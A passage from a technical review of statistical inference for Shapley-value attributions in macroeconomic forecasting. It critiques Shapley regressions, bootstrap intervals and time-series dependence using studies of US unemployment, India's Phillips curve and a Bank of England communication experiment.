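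Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, avoid the problem by testing the whole attribution curve instead of a single score. Squaring the curve makes the score flat around zero, so the first-order variance disappears there, but the curve itself has no such flat point. The curve is usually too rough to estimate at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, so they smooth it by taking a weighted average over neighbouring values. With suitable weights, the smoothed curve is zero everywhere only if the original is, so testing whether the smoothed curve is zero also tests whether the predictor matters.

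Their method handles the case of zero importance without a floor or a split designed to add noise. But they developed it to identify which patients benefit from a treatment, using data on independent individuals, and their confidence bands apply to the smoothed curve. An economist could not use those bands to measure the uncertainty of this month's attribution.

### What still has no interval

Before 2020, Shapley values had almost no asymptotic theory. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had worked out the distribution of the simulation error in 2014, and others had bootstrapped the shares of $R^2$, but little work covered the error from limited data in nonlinear models. Asymptotic normality is now known to hold for several kinds of Shapley value, including the average absolute SHAP value, under precisely stated conditions.

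Much of what forecasters publish is still not covered by these results. The bar chart of average absolute SHAP values from standard software uses the uncorrected average, so the new intervals don't apply to it as an estimate of the true regression function's score. When the target is the true function, none of the theorems covers the attribution of a single forecast from a random forest, boosted trees or a neural network. Nor do they cover the curves economists draw through such attributions to find bends in the Phillips curve.

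The Shapley share is another gap. It has kinks and depends on every predictor's curve at once, and Whitehouse and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend their smoothing to other scores with kinks. Performance-based Shapley values differ from Williamson and Feng's measure because they keep the fitted models, which change over the test period, instead of refitting them for each coalition.

Software lags behind theory. According to Gnasso, the packages shapr and xplainfi both estimate conditional Shapley importance, but neither provides intervals with established coverage. The developers of xplainfi left out the intervals that an earlier method suggested because nobody had shown how often they contain the true value. Economists can also test predictors with a Shapley regression or bootstrap their models, but the theorems described here do not validate those procedures. The theorems also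 all assume independent observations, and monthly economic data are not independent.

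## Can a regression on Shapley values supply valid p-values?

The studies of US unemployment, financial crises and India's Phillips curve get their p-values for individual predictors from a Shapley regression, which is an ordinary linear regression of the observed outcome on a model's attributions. Joseph developed the method in *From interpretability to inference* so that economists could test the predictors of a nonlinear model much as they test the coefficients of a linear one. Joseph first published the paper as a Bank of England working paper in March 2019 and last revised it in December 2024. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) offers another way to get p-values, by linking Shapley values to tests of conditional independence.

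### Regressing outcomes on attributions

The forecaster fits a model on training data and computes the attribution $\phi_k(x_i)$ of each predictor $k$ for every observation $i$ in a separate test sample. She then estimates

$$y_i=\beta^S_0+\sum_k\beta^S_k\,\phi_k(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

on the test sample. For each predictor, she tests the null hypothesis that $\beta^S_k$ is zero or less. The test is one-sided because an attribution already includes the direction of the effect. If a model has learned that high interest rates lower inflation, a high rate gets a negative attribution, and the coefficient is positive if inflation does turn out lower. A negative coefficient means that outcomes moved against the attributions.

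If the model has learned the data-generating process exactly, the outcome is the base value plus the attributions plus noise, so every regression coefficient is 1. A predictor that plays no part in the process can still get small attributions, because the model has fitted coincidences in the training data. Those attributions are unrelated to the outcome in new data, so the predictor's coefficient converges to 0 as the test sample grows. Under the assumptions of Joseph's theorem, 1 and 0 are the only possible limits. The same holds for interactions, which he separates from the effects of single predictors with the Shapley–Taylor index.

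Joseph reads coefficients other than 1 as signs of incomplete learning. A coefficient of 2 means the model understates the predictor's effect, since the forecaster would have to double the attributions to match the outcomes. A coefficient of 0.5 means the model overstates the effect by a factor of two.

### What a small p-value establishes

Joseph writes that a forecaster who rejects the hypothesis that the true coefficient is at most zero accepts the alternative that it is 1, although he adds that the estimate may be far from 1. But a forecaster can reject both zero and 1. For example, an estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1 is four standard errors above zero and six below 1.

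Such a predictor may even make the forecast worse. In the linear calculation used earlier for the PBSV, a predictor had coefficient $w$ in the model and true coefficient $\beta$ in the test period. The Shapley regression coefficient is then $\beta/w$, and the PBSV is $w(w-2\beta)\sigma^2$, which is negative only if $\beta/w$ exceeds one half. In the structural-break example, $w$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.4. With enough data, the Shapley regression would give this predictor a tiny p-value, even though it raises the mean squared error by 0.2. A forecaster who wants to show that a predictor improves accuracy in this setting should test whether the coefficient exceeds one half, because a coefficient above zero only shows that permutation importance is positive.

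Even a coefficient of exactly 1 does not show that the attributions are right. Suppose a predictor $x$ has a standard normal distribution and contributes $x+x^2-1$ to the outcome, but the model has learned only the straight line $x$. The coefficient is 1 because $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated. Yet when $x$ is −2, the attribution is −2 and the true contribution is +1. An economist looking for a bend in the Phillips curve could likewise get a coefficient of 1 from a model that fits only a straight line.

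Joseph addresses this by repeating the regression in different regions of the data. He shows that the attributions are unbiased everywhere only if the coefficient is 1 in every region. In this example, the coefficient is −1.2 when $x$ is negative and 3.2 when it is positive, so the check would reveal the error. But the check requires enough observations in each region, and the regions that interest economists most, such as deep recessions, have the fewest.

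### Four assumptions

Joseph's results rest on four assumptions:

- The observations are independent and come from the same distribution.
- The data contain every variable in the data-generating process. They may also contain irrelevant ones.
- The model converges to the true function as the training sample grows.
- Its attributions converge at least as fast as the coefficients of a linear regression, whose errors shrink like $m^{-1/2}$ with $m$ observations.

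Monthly economic data do not meet the first assumption, and Joseph leaves dependence over time and omitted variables to future work.

The second assumption matters because a proxy can pass the test. Suppose that industrial production drives the outcome, but the dataset contains only employment growth, which has a correlation of 0.8 with industrial production. A good model will use employment growth, whose Shapley regression coefficient will be close to 1 with a tiny p-value. This is no problem for forecasting, but an economist would be wrong to conclude that employment growth belongs to the data-generating process.

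The third assumption supports Joseph's consistency theorem, which states that if the model converges to the true function, each attribution converges to its true value. For a fixed value function, an attribution is a weighted sum of averages of the model's outputs. The marginal value function includes outputs for artificial combinations of predictors, but Joseph assumes convergence only at the test observations, so the attributions may not converge to their true values. Suppose the dataset contains two identical series, and the first drives the outcome while the model uses the second. The forecasts are then right every month although the attributions are wrong, and the Shapley regression still gives the second series a coefficient of 1.

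Joseph's proof assumes that the predictors are independent, which makes the artificial combinations as common as real ones. He argues that adding interaction terms extends the proof to dependent predictors, but the example with identical series has no interactions. With the marginal value function, the theorem therefore requires either independent predictors or a model that is also correct for combinations absent from its training data.

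### Can cross-fitting make up for slow learning?

The fourth assumption is difficult for flexible models, which usually learn more slowly than linear regressions. Joseph's solution is cross-fitting. The forecaster divides the $m$ observations into $K$ equal folds, trains the model on all but one fold, and computes attributions for the fold left out. She repeats this until every observation has attributions from a model that did not use it. With more folds, each training sample is larger and each test fold smaller. If the model's error shrinks like $m^{-\xi}$, with $\xi$ below one half, Joseph sets

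$$K\ge\lceil m^{1-2\xi}\rceil+1 .$$

With 10,000 observations and $\xi=1/4$, this gives 101 folds of about 99 observations. Ignoring constants, the model's error is $10{,}000^{-1/4}=0.1$, which is no larger than the sampling error of a regression on one test fold, $99^{-1/2}\approx 0.1$.

But the forecaster uses cross-fitting to get results from all 10,000 observations. When she pools the folds, the sampling error falls to 0.01, but the model's error stays at 0.1. Using more folds cannot reduce the model's error, because even a model trained on every observation would have an error of about 0.1. Joseph's argument therefore covers a regression on one fold but not the pooled regression.

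For macroeconomic samples, the formula gives folds that are too small to use. With ten predictors and a function with two derivatives, the best guaranteed rate is $\xi=1/7$. A sample of 359 months, the length of the test period in the unemployment study, would then need 68 folds of five or six months each, too few observations for a regression on ten attributions.

The earlier version of the paper, *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, also relied on a training sample much larger than the test sample. It suggested taking the median coefficient across folds and adjusting the confidence level for the variation between splits. The studies of US unemployment and India's Phillips curve both cite this version.

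A p-value is easier to defend if the forecaster tests a narrower claim. She can keep the fitted model fixed and test only whether its attributions are associated with outcomes in the population that the test observations come from. The attributions are then transformed predictors, so standard regression theory applies even if the model does not converge, provided that the test observations are independent of each other and of the training data.

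The stronger claim, that a predictor belongs to the data-generating process, does need a model that has learned well. If a model has missed the curve in one predictor's effect, the attributions of an irrelevant predictor correlated with it can account for the missing curve and get a small p-value.

### The training bootstrap

A Shapley regression tests a predictor over many observations. To measure the uncertainty of a single attribution, Joseph proposes a training bootstrap. The forecaster refits the model on random resamples of the training data and computes the attributions for the same test observation each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The attributions also depend on how observations are assigned to folds, so the forecaster measures that variation separately and adds it to the interval. If the bootstrap interval extends 0.10 on either side and the variation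 between fold assignments is 0.04, the combined interval extends 0.14 on either side.

The bootstrap would provide an interval for one attribution from a random forest or a neural network, which the theorems in the previous section do not. Joseph concludes that the bootstrap is valid in large samples. He proves that models fitted to resamples converge to the true function, as the original model does, and that the variance of their attributions approaches that of the original attributions.

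The bootstrap variance and the true variance both shrink to zero as the sample grows, so the difference between them would vanish even if the first were always a quarter of the second. Suppose an attribution's true standard error is 0.2, the bootstrap gives 0.1, and both halve whenever the sample quadruples. A 95 per cent interval is then always half as wide as it should be and covers the true value in only 67 per cent of samples. To prove that the intervals have the right coverage, Joseph would have to show that the ratio of the two variances approaches 1 and that any bias shrinks faster than the standard error. If the bias is as large as the standard error, a 95 per cent interval of the correct width covers the true value in 83 per cent of samples.

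### A simulation with a known answer

Joseph tested the regression on simulated data with a treatment $t$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two independent standard normal variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The outcome is

$$y=t+t z_1+z_1z_2+\text{noise}.$$

The treatment raises the outcome by 1 on average, but by more for people with a high $z_1$. The models' only inputs were $t$, $z_1$ and $z_2$, so they had to learn the interactions from the data. Joseph fitted random forests, support vector machines and neural networks to samples of different sizes, then split their predictions into all possible single effects and interactions.

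The coefficients for the three real components approached 1 in all three types of model. The coefficients for the spurious components did not converge as the sample grew, but their 99 per cent intervals always included zero, and these components' share of the predictions fell towards zero. Depending on the model, a few hundred to a thousand observations were enough to tell real components from spurious ones.

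A linear model shows why the coefficients can remain unsettled even though the theorem gives them a limit of 0. By chance, the training sample gives an irrelevant predictor a small coefficient, and the test sample would give it a different one. The Shapley regression coefficient is the test coefficient divided by the training coefficient. If the two samples are the same size, both chance coefficients shrink at the same rate as the samples grow, so their ratio does not shrink, and it is larger than 1 in absolute value half of the time. The standard error is also large, so the test can still work, but an estimate near 1 is evidence of a real effect only if its standard error is small.

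The random forest also shows that an effect can pass the test even when the model hasn't learned its shape well. With 1,000 observations, the interaction between the treatment and $z_1$ was highly significant in every model. The support vector machine had learned the true straight line almost perfectly, but the forest still fit it less accurately because trees approximate a smooth slope with steps.

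The conditions were easier than those in macroeconomics. The observations were independent, there were only three predictors and none was missing, and the predictors explained more than 90 per cent of the outcome's variance.

### Who benefits from a simpler message?

Joseph then applied the method to an experiment on how well the public understands the Bank of England. About 1,100 people read a randomly assigned version of a summary of a monetary policy decision. The control group read plain text, while the treated group saw a version with pictures and simple wording that related the decision to experiences such as grocery shopping. On a comprehension test scored out of 7, the control group averaged 2.53 and the treated group 3.80.

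Joseph used seven models to estimate the effect of the simpler version on each person. Three predicted the score directly from the treatment and personal characteristics. The fourth was a causal forest, a random forest designed to estimate treatment effects. The other three used the X-learner, which models the treated and control groups separately and combines the results. The models' estimates of the average effect on the treated group ranged from 1.19 to 1.40 points, compared with 1.33 from a linear regression.

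He then regressed the test scores on the estimated effects, first for everyone and then for the treated group alone.

| Model | Coefficient, full sample | Coefficient, treated group | 95% interval, treated group | p-value, treated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.33 | −0.33 to 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Support vector machine | 1.02 | 0.99 | −0.16 to 2.09 | 0.04 |
| Neural network | 0.91 | 0.30 | −0.76 to 1.50 | 0.31 |
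| Causal forest | 1.01 | 0.24 | −1.38 to 1.76 | 0.37 |
| X-learner, random forest | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.08 to 1.29 | 0.02 |
| X-learner, support vector machine | 0.97 | 1.52 | 0.93 to 2.11 | <0.01 |
| X-learner, neural network | 0.84 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.89 | 0.06 |

All seven models passed on the full sample, with p-values below 0.01, but a model that predicted the same gain of 1.27 points for every treated person would also have passed, with a coefficient of 1. The regression on the treated group tests whether people with larger predicted gains had higher scores, and only three models passed it at the 5 per cent level. For one of them, the support vector machine, the interval includes zero because it is two-sided and the test is one-sided.

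The treated-group regression also includes only the estimated treatment effect and a constant, although scores depend on how much people would have understood without the simpler version. Suppose each extra decade of age raises the score by 0.3 points whichever version people read, and raises the gain from the simpler version by 0.1 points. Scores among treated people then rise by 0.4 points per decade, so the coefficient on the estimated gain is 4 instead of 1, even if the model estimates the gain perfectly. The limits of 1 and 0 apply only if the regression includes all the components of the prediction.

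This matters for Joseph's finding about age. The two support vector models estimated that the benefit of the simpler version rose with age until somewhere between 60 and 70. When he regressed the treated group's scores on the attribution for this interaction alone, the coefficients were 5.01 and 2.79. Both were highly significant, and both intervals excluded 1. Joseph concludes that the shape of the age effect may be trustworthy but its size is not. The high coefficients could mean that the models understate how much more older people gain, or that older people score higher whichever text they read.

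### US unemployment

Buckmann and Joseph ran a Shapley regression on their out-of-sample forecasts of US unemployment from 1990 to 2019. The table below gives the results for gradient boosting and ridge regression from their Bank of England working paper, which later appeared in the *International Journal of Central Banking* in October 2023. The signed share is what they call the Shapley share coefficient.

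| Predictor | Coefficient, boosting | Coefficient, ridge | p-value, boosting | p-value, ridge | Signed share, boosting | Signed share, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.132 | 2.280 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −0.217 | −0.185 |
| S&P 500 | 0.942 | 0.907 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −0.191 | −0.317 |
| Consumption | 1.103 | 0.966 | <0.001 | 0.012 | −0.177 | −0.173 |
| Past unemployment | 1.443 | 9.789 | <0.001 | <0.001 | +0.175 | +0.031 |
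| Business loans | 3.086 | 5.615 | <0.001 | 0.006 | −0.066 | −0.035 |
| Treasury bill rate | 4.273 | −6.816 | <0.001 | >0.999 | −0.062 | −0.042 |
| Personal income | −0.394 | −0.658 | 0.682 | 0.870 | +0.040 | +0.138 |
| Oil price | 0.298 | −2.256 | 0.387 | 0.973 | −0.035 | −0.055 |
| Consumer prices | 0.272 | −4.294 | 0.438 | 0.875 | +0.021 | +0.014 |
| M2 money stock | −8.468 | −18.545 | >0.999 | 0.994 | −0.016 | −0.009 |

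For gradient boosting, the coefficients of industrial production, share prices and consumption are close to 1. These three variables and past unemployment account for 76 per cent of the model's absolute attributions. This suggests that the largest attributions were about the right size on average.

Business loans have an equally small p-value, but their coefficient of 3.086 means that the model captured only about a third of their effect. The p-value rounds to 0.000, so the estimate is at least 3.3 standard errors above zero, and the standard error is at most 0.94. This puts the estimate at least 2.2 standard errors above 1, which is enough to reject a coefficient of 1. By the same calculation, the coefficient of the Treasury bill rate, 4.273, is at least 2.5 standard errors above 1.

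Past unemployment, with a ridge coefficient of 9.789, is the clearest case of a significant predictor that the model used badly. Ridge regression learned almost nothing from it until the financial crisis, so its attributions were tiny. They pointed in the right direction but needed to be almost ten times as large. Someone looking only at p-values would conclude that ridge regression and gradient boosting handled past unemployment equally well.

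The M2 money stock's coefficient of −8.468 does not fit the theory. An irrelevant predictor can easily get a large negative coefficient, but its standard error should also be large, so the p-value should not be extreme. M2's one-sided p-value rounds to 1.000, which puts the estimate at least 3.3 standard errors below zero. That would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tests. Money growth may have had a different relation to unemployment in the training data than in the test period, or the standard errors may be too small because the twelve-month forecasts overlap. The paper does not specify which standard errors it uses. M2 accounts for only 1.6 per cent of the attributions, so it did little harm to the forecasts, but the result casts doubt on the small p-values in the same table.

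Six predictors are significant for gradient boosting and five for ridge regression. Buckmann and Joseph take this as further evidence that flexible models use nonlinear relations, but a difference of one predictor is weak support, especially since the p-values may be unreliable.

Buckmann and Joseph also suggest using the table to refine a model, by dropping variables with negative coefficients or changing the period of analysis until the coefficients align better with the outcome. This may help the forecasts, but p-values computed after such a search no longer have their usual meaning. If an analyst tries five separate periods and keeps the best, an irrelevant predictor has a 23 per cent chance of being significant at the 5 per cent level in at least one of them.

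### The Shapley share coefficient

The Shapley share coefficient is meant to resemble an entry in an ordinary regression table:

$$\Gamma_k=\text{sign}_k\times\bar\psi_k .$$

Here $\bar\psi_k$ is the predictor's Shapley share. The sign comes from a linear regression of the outcome on the predictors themselves, and stars show the significance level from the Shapley regression. For industrial production in the boosting model, the result is −0.217 with three stars. The minus sign means that stronger production goes with lower unemployment a year later. Production accounts for 21.7 per cent of the absolute attributions, and the three stars mean that the p-value is below 0.01.

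In an ordinary regression table, three stars mean that the coefficient shown is significantly different from zero. Here the stars next to the share coefficient refer to $\beta^S_k$, which the share coefficient leaves out. The ridge entry for past unemployment is +0.031 with three stars, but the stars refer to a coefficient of 9.789, which the entry does not show. There is also no standard error for the share.

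The sign can also mislead, because a single sign can't show that an effect changes direction. For example, business loans have a minus sign, although gradient boosting learned a U-shaped relation. Buckmann and Joseph warn that the share coefficient is a marginal effect only if the model is linear, and that no single statistic can fully describe a nonlinear model.

### India's Phillips curve

Pratap and colleagues used a Shapley regression to test the predictors in their random forest for Indian inflation. Expected inflation had a coefficient of 1.033 and past inflation 0.951, which they interpret as near-perfect alignment. The output gap had a coefficient of 1.958 and the rainfall deviation 1.621, so the model appears to understate both. All four were significant at the 1 per cent level, even though the model hardly uses the output gap.

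However, they estimated the regression on attributions for the entire sample, including quarters used to train the model. Joseph's theory requires a separate test sample because a model's attributions are bound to correlate with the outcomes it was fitted to. If the model is a linear regression fitted to the same data as the Shapley regression, every coefficient in the Shapley regression is exactly 1, even for an irrelevant predictor. The t-statistic is then the absolute value of the usual one, so the one-sided test finds an irrelevant predictor significant in 10 per cent of samples instead of 5. A random forest can fit its training data much more closely than a linear regression, so the problem may be worse.

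The results look like those of an in-sample test. The regression uses 21 attributions and, after allowing for lags, about 89 quarters of data. All 21 coefficients are positive, and 13 are significant at the 10 per cent level. One of the significant coefficients is 8.25, for a predictor with a share of 0.1 per cent. By contrast, in the out-of-sample regressions for US unemployment, two of the ten coefficients were negative for gradient boosting and five for ridge regression.

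Pratap and colleagues found that every series in their data was stationary around a trend and that most had nonlinear dynamics. They also found long-range dependence, in which shocks affect a series for a long time, in every series except the output gap, including inflation. They took these results as a reason to use flexible forecasting models. But long-range dependence violates the first assumption behind their p-values, that the observations are independent.

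## Do the guarantees hold for economic time series?

The theorems behind confidence intervals and p-values for Shapley values assume that each observation is an independent draw from an unchanging population. Monthly macroeconomic data don't meet this assumption, though data on thousands of hospital patients or car loans come close. Monthly macroeconomic data also fit several of the theorems' other assumptions poorly.

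| Assumption | Which results need it | Monthly macroeconomic data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent observations | All the theorems | Neighbouring months share shocks and often part of the outcome |
| The same distribution throughout | All the theorems | Relations and volatility change |
| A model error that shrinks fast enough | Results about the best possible forecast | A few hundred months, ten or more predictors |
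| Predictors that are not too closely related | Average absolute SHAP values, conditional importance | Most series follow the business cycle |
| Test data unrelated to the training data | Shapley regressions | A random split puts neighbouring months on both sides |

For their unemployment study, Buckmann and Joseph converted most series to changes or growth rates, and a standard test rejected a unit root in every one of them, which means that shocks to the series eventually fade. But a series can pass this test even if each month closely resembles the last, or if its relation to unemployment has changed.

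### Overlapping forecasts

The change in unemployment from January 2008 to January 2009 and the change from February 2008 to February 2009 share eleven monthly changes, so an unexpected jump in November 2008 can make the forecasts of both too low. If the monthly surprises are independent and equally variable, the errors of two forecasts made $k$ months apart have a correlation of $1-k/12$, which is 0.92 for adjacent months and 0.5 for forecasts six months apart.

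The variance of an average over $n$ months is approximately

$$\frac1n\Bigl(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma_k\Bigr),$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of one month's value and $\gamma_k$ the covariance between values $k$ months apart. The usual formula keeps only $\gamma_0$. With overlapping twelve-month errors, the sum in brackets is $12\gamma_0$, so 359 months of forecasts are worth only about 30 independent ones for estimating the average error.

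The next table shows the same calculation for other statistics. The calculation assumes that monthly changes in the predictors are also independent, and that attributions are proportional to the predictors. Real monthly changes tend to persist, which would make the problem worse.

| Statistic | The usual standard error is too small by a factor of | False alarms in a one-sided 5 per cent test |
|---|---|---|
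| Average error | 3.5 | 32% |
| Average squared error | 2.8 | 28% |
| Shapley regression coefficient, predictor is a twelve-month change | 2.8 | 28% |
| Shapley regression coefficient, predictor is a three-month change | 1.7 | 16% |

The Diebold–Mariano tests in the unemployment study ignore this overlap. When the horizon is set to twelve months, the random forest has no significant advantage over the autoregression. Buckmann and Joseph warn only about comparisons with autoregressions, but the warning applies to every comparison in their table because the other models also forecast twelve months ahead. If the differences in loss between gradient boosting and AR1 are as persistent as the squared errors above, the correct p-value is about 0.29 instead of 0.063.

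The Shapley regressions may have the same fault, since the paper does not say which standard errors they use. Joseph notes that a Shapley regression can allow for dependence over time, but only if the analyst chooses standard errors that do so. The paper reports p-values of 0.000 for both past unemployment and industrial production, so each could be as high as 0.0005. If they come from the usual formula, a value of 0.0005 should be about 0.12 for past unemployment, a twelve-month change, and 0.02 for industrial production, a three-month change. The actual p-values may be small enough to remain significant after correction, but readers cannot determine this from the rounded figures.

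A simple check is to run the regression on one month per year, so that the outcomes no longer overlap. This leaves about 30 observations, which is few for ten attributions. The forecaster can repeat the check for each calendar month and see whether the conclusions depend on the month chosen.

### Is there a theory for dependent data?

Asymptotic normality can still hold when observations are dependent. Central limit theorems exist for mixing processes, in which the dependence between two observations fades as the time between them grows. Joseph cites research on when machine-learning models can learn from such data. But as of December 2026, no published theorem appears to combine these results into confidence intervals for Shapley values.

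Extending the theorem that Gnasso published in September 2026 to time series would require changing its proof and its standard error. The proof applies the central limit theorem for independent observations, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the monthly contributions divided by $\sqrt n$, which leaves out the covariances between months. Replacing that formula would be fairly easy. It would be harder to show that the fitted model and the estimated distribution of the predictors still converge fast enough, and that the data used to estimate them are nearly independent of the data used for the average.

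Random splits violate this last condition. If a forecaster assigns months to five folds at random and trains on four of them, the training data contain, on average, about 18 of the 22 other months whose twelve-month outcomes overlap with that of a given test month. Buckmann and Joseph chose each model's settings in two ways, using random folds and using five consecutive blocks separated by twelve-month gaps. Gradient boosting and support vector regression produced substantially better forecasts with the blocks.

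Their out-of-bag predictions, which supplied the curves for unemployment and business loans, also come from random splits. Gradient boosting had an error of 0.431 on these predictions and 0.559 out of sample, while ridge regression had errors of 0.584 and 0.639. The two exercises cover different periods, but the larger gap for boosting is what one would expect if a flexible model can use neighbouring months to predict the month left out.

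The mixing assumption may fail. Pratap and colleagues found long-range dependence in Indian inflation, and averages of such series converge more slowly. If the standard error shrinks like $n^{-0.2}$ instead of $n^{-0.5}$, quadrupling the data reduces it by 24 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

### Resampling in blocks

Even without a theorem, a forecaster can resample the data to estimate how much the results vary. The ordinary bootstrap draws single months, which destroys the dependence between them. The block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive months, joins them until the new sample is as long as the original, and repeats the calculation on it. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes it as designed for correlated observations, to which the usual central limit theorem does not directly apply.

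The blocks must be long because the dependence is lost wherever two blocks meet. *Training on the Future* (2026), which compares forecasting models that adapt as new data arrive, uses blocks twice as long as the seasonal cycle and warns that its intervals would be too narrow if the dependence lasted longer than a block. The table shows the size of this effect for the average of 359 overlapping twelve-month errors, under the same assumptions as before.

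| Block length | Number of blocks in the sample | Estimated standard error, relative to the true one | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 359 | 29% | 43% |
| 12 months | 30 | 82% | 89% |
| 24 months | 15 | 91% | 93% |
| 36 months | 10 | 94% | 94% |

These are averages over many samples. With only ten or fifteen blocks, the standard error from any one sample is a rough estimate, so longer blocks are not always better. The Newey–West standard errors that economists often use in regressions give less weight to covariances at longer lags. With eleven lags, they have the same average shortfall as twelve-month blocks.

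The interval's meaning depends on what the forecaster resamples. Resampling blocks of test months, with the forecasts and attributions held fixed, shows how much a Shapley regression or a PBSV depends on the test period. If she instead resamples blocks of training months, refits the model and explains the same forecast each time, the interval shows how much that forecast's attributions depend on the training history. This second version is Joseph's training bootstrap with blocks instead of single months. Each month's predictors have to stay paired with the outcome twelve months later. Neither version has been proved to give correct coverage for boosted trees or neural networks, and refitting does not remove the bias caused by a model's smoothing.

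In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) applied the idea to estimates of Singapore's current GDP growth, using about seventy variables from 1990 to 2023. He resampled one-year blocks, keeping predictors and outcomes together, and put 95 per cent intervals around each variable's importance. A forecaster could resample average absolute Shapley attributions in the same way, although Attolico used other importance measures. *tsbootstrap* (2024) describes software that resamples time series and can be combined with a tool that fits a forecasting model to each resampled series.

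Some versions of the method keep too much of the original history. *TsSHAP* (2023) tests explanations of single-series forecasts by separating the smooth trend and cycle from the remainder, resampling only the remainder in blocks, and adding the trend and cycle back. Every artificial history therefore has the same booms and recessions. This is a reasonable test of whether small disturbances change an explanation, but it would tell an economist little about how the explanation might have differed with another set of recessions, which is a large part of the uncertainty in the unemployment study.

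Comparing two models requires resampling the differences between their errors, because the same shocks hit both models. *Physics-informed machine learning* instead suggests computing a separate interval for each model's average error and checking whether the two overlap, which ignores the correlation between them. If each average error has a standard error of 0.05 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of only 0.022, so a gap of 0.05 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The separate intervals would overlap unless the gap exceeded 0.22. *Training on the Future* resamples the paired differences, and the same approach works for comparing the PBSVs of two predictors.

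### A new model every year

Buckmann and Joseph refitted their machine-learning models every twelve months and searched for new settings every 36 months, so their 359 forecasts come from 30 fits and ten searches. An attribution can change from one year to the next because the predictor's value has changed, because the model or its background data have changed, or because the economy now works differently.

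The linear example from the first section shows how to separate some of these. In that example, energy prices grew 8 per cent, compared with an average of 3 per cent, and their coefficient was 0.2. Suppose that a year later growth is 6 per cent, the average has risen to 3.2 per cent and the refitted coefficient is 0.25.

| Change | Attribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attribution | 1.00 | |
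| New growth rate | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| New coefficient | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| New average | 0.70 | −0.05 |

The differences depend on the order of the steps, as marginal contributions do. They also don't show why the coefficient changed. If the first coefficient came from 30 years of independent data and had a standard error of 0.05, one more year from the same economy would typically move it by about 0.01. A move of 0.05 would then be strong evidence that the economy had changed. There is no such simple benchmark for a flexible model, because new settings or a new random seed can also change its attributions.

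A real change in the economy may take years to appear in the attributions. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.2 for 30 years and then jumps to 0.6. With an expanding window and equally volatile data, the estimate reaches only 0.26 after five years and 0.30 after ten. The attributions would drift upwards for decades after a single break. After ten years, a ten-year rolling window would contain only data from after the break, but its standard error would be twice the expanding window's.

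Buckmann and Joseph's results show this trade-off. Gradient boosting had an error of 0.83 with a five-year window and 0.56 with all past data. Ridge regression had its lowest error, 0.61, with windows of 20 to 30 years, and an error of 0.64 with all past data. Buckmann and Joseph suggest that flexible models can store several regimes at once, while a linear model has to fit one line to all of them.

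Ridge regression associated rising unemployment with further rises only after 2008. Gradient boosting fitted an inverted U both before and after the crisis. This stability makes it less likely that the crisis made unemployment more persistent, which an economist might have concluded from the ridge model alone. The new ridge coefficient rests on 23 months of high unemployment growth, which contain fewer than two non-overlapping years and so are close to a single observation of one slump. Neither the ridge coefficient nor the inverted U has an error band.

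García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, suggest watching changes in explanations as an indicator of structural change. The ridge example shows that this indicator can give a false alarm. It can also miss a break, because attributions do not use the outcome being forecast and will reflect the old relation until the model is refitted. PBSVs react to breaks, but only once outcomes are known.

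A more informative check applies each successive model to the same month, with the same background data, so that any differences in the attributions come from the models. The forecaster can compare these differences with those she gets from new seeds and from block resampling of the earlier training data. If a refit changes the attributions no more than resampling does, she has no evidence that the economy has changed.

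### Ninety-seven predictors

Buckmann and Joseph also trained their models on all 97 series in the database with no missing values. Accuracy barely changed for most of the machine-learning models, but the explanations became much more diffuse.

| Model | Error with 10 predictors | Error with 97 predictors | Share of the top ten | Predictors needed for an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.55 | 41% | 39 |
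| Neural network | 0.59 | 0.57 | 34% | 47 |
| Support vector regression | 0.57 | 0.57 | 32% | 53 |

The models also differed more in which predictors mattered. The Shapley shares of the neural network and support vector regression had a correlation of 0.93, but their correlations with those of the random forest were only 0.70 and 0.69. With ten predictors, the curves for individual predictors had similar shapes across the three models, but this was no longer true. So models with nearly the same accuracy led to different explanations of the economy, and their forecast errors were little help in choosing between them.

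Buckmann and Joseph attribute this to the small sample and the slow convergence of flexible models with many predictors. At the best guaranteed rate for a function with two derivatives, halving the error takes 128 times as much data with ten predictors and about 1.6 quadrillion times as much with 97. This is a worst case, and the real relation is presumably much simpler, which is why the forecasts were good. But the theorems require the model to converge at a certain speed, and good forecasts from a few hundred months do not show that it does.

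Even the models with ten predictors probably learn too slowly for some of the theory. For an earlier version of his paper, Joseph ran simulations with three predictors and independent observations. Errors shrank like $m^{-0.25}$ for random forests, $m^{-0.28}$ for neural networks and $m^{-0.33}$ for support vector machines, where $m$ is the sample size. That version limits the test sample to $m_{\text{train}}^{2\xi}$ observations, where $\xi$ is the exponent of the convergence rate. The first unemployment models had fewer than 360 months of training data, so the limit would be fewer than 20 test months for a random forest and fewer than 50 for a support vector machine, but the actual test period had 359. Joseph argues that the limit is necessary for a coefficient's confidence interval but not for a test against zero.

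Correlation among the predictors is a separate problem. After the conversion to changes, the median absolute correlation among the output and income series was 0.43. This is below the limit of 0.5 in the theorem for average absolute SHAP values. But for normal data, the limit also applies to the correlation between any combination of the known predictors and any combination of the unknown ones. If ten series all have correlations of 0.43 with each other, each has a correlation of 0.61 with the best linear combination of the other nine, which is above the limit.

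Economists often summarise many correlated series in a few principal components, which are weighted averages that capture as much of the common movement as possible. With only two components, the random forest, neural network and support vector regression all had errors of 0.52, lower than any model with the ten original predictors. However, none of the 97 series then had a U-shaped or inverted-U relation with the forecast. This is weak evidence against the inverted U for past unemployment, because a model that uses only two components must produce similar curves for all the series that load on the same component. But it does mean that the inverted U depends on how the analyst prepares the data, and that models without it can be more accurate.

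### Groups, seeds and data vintages

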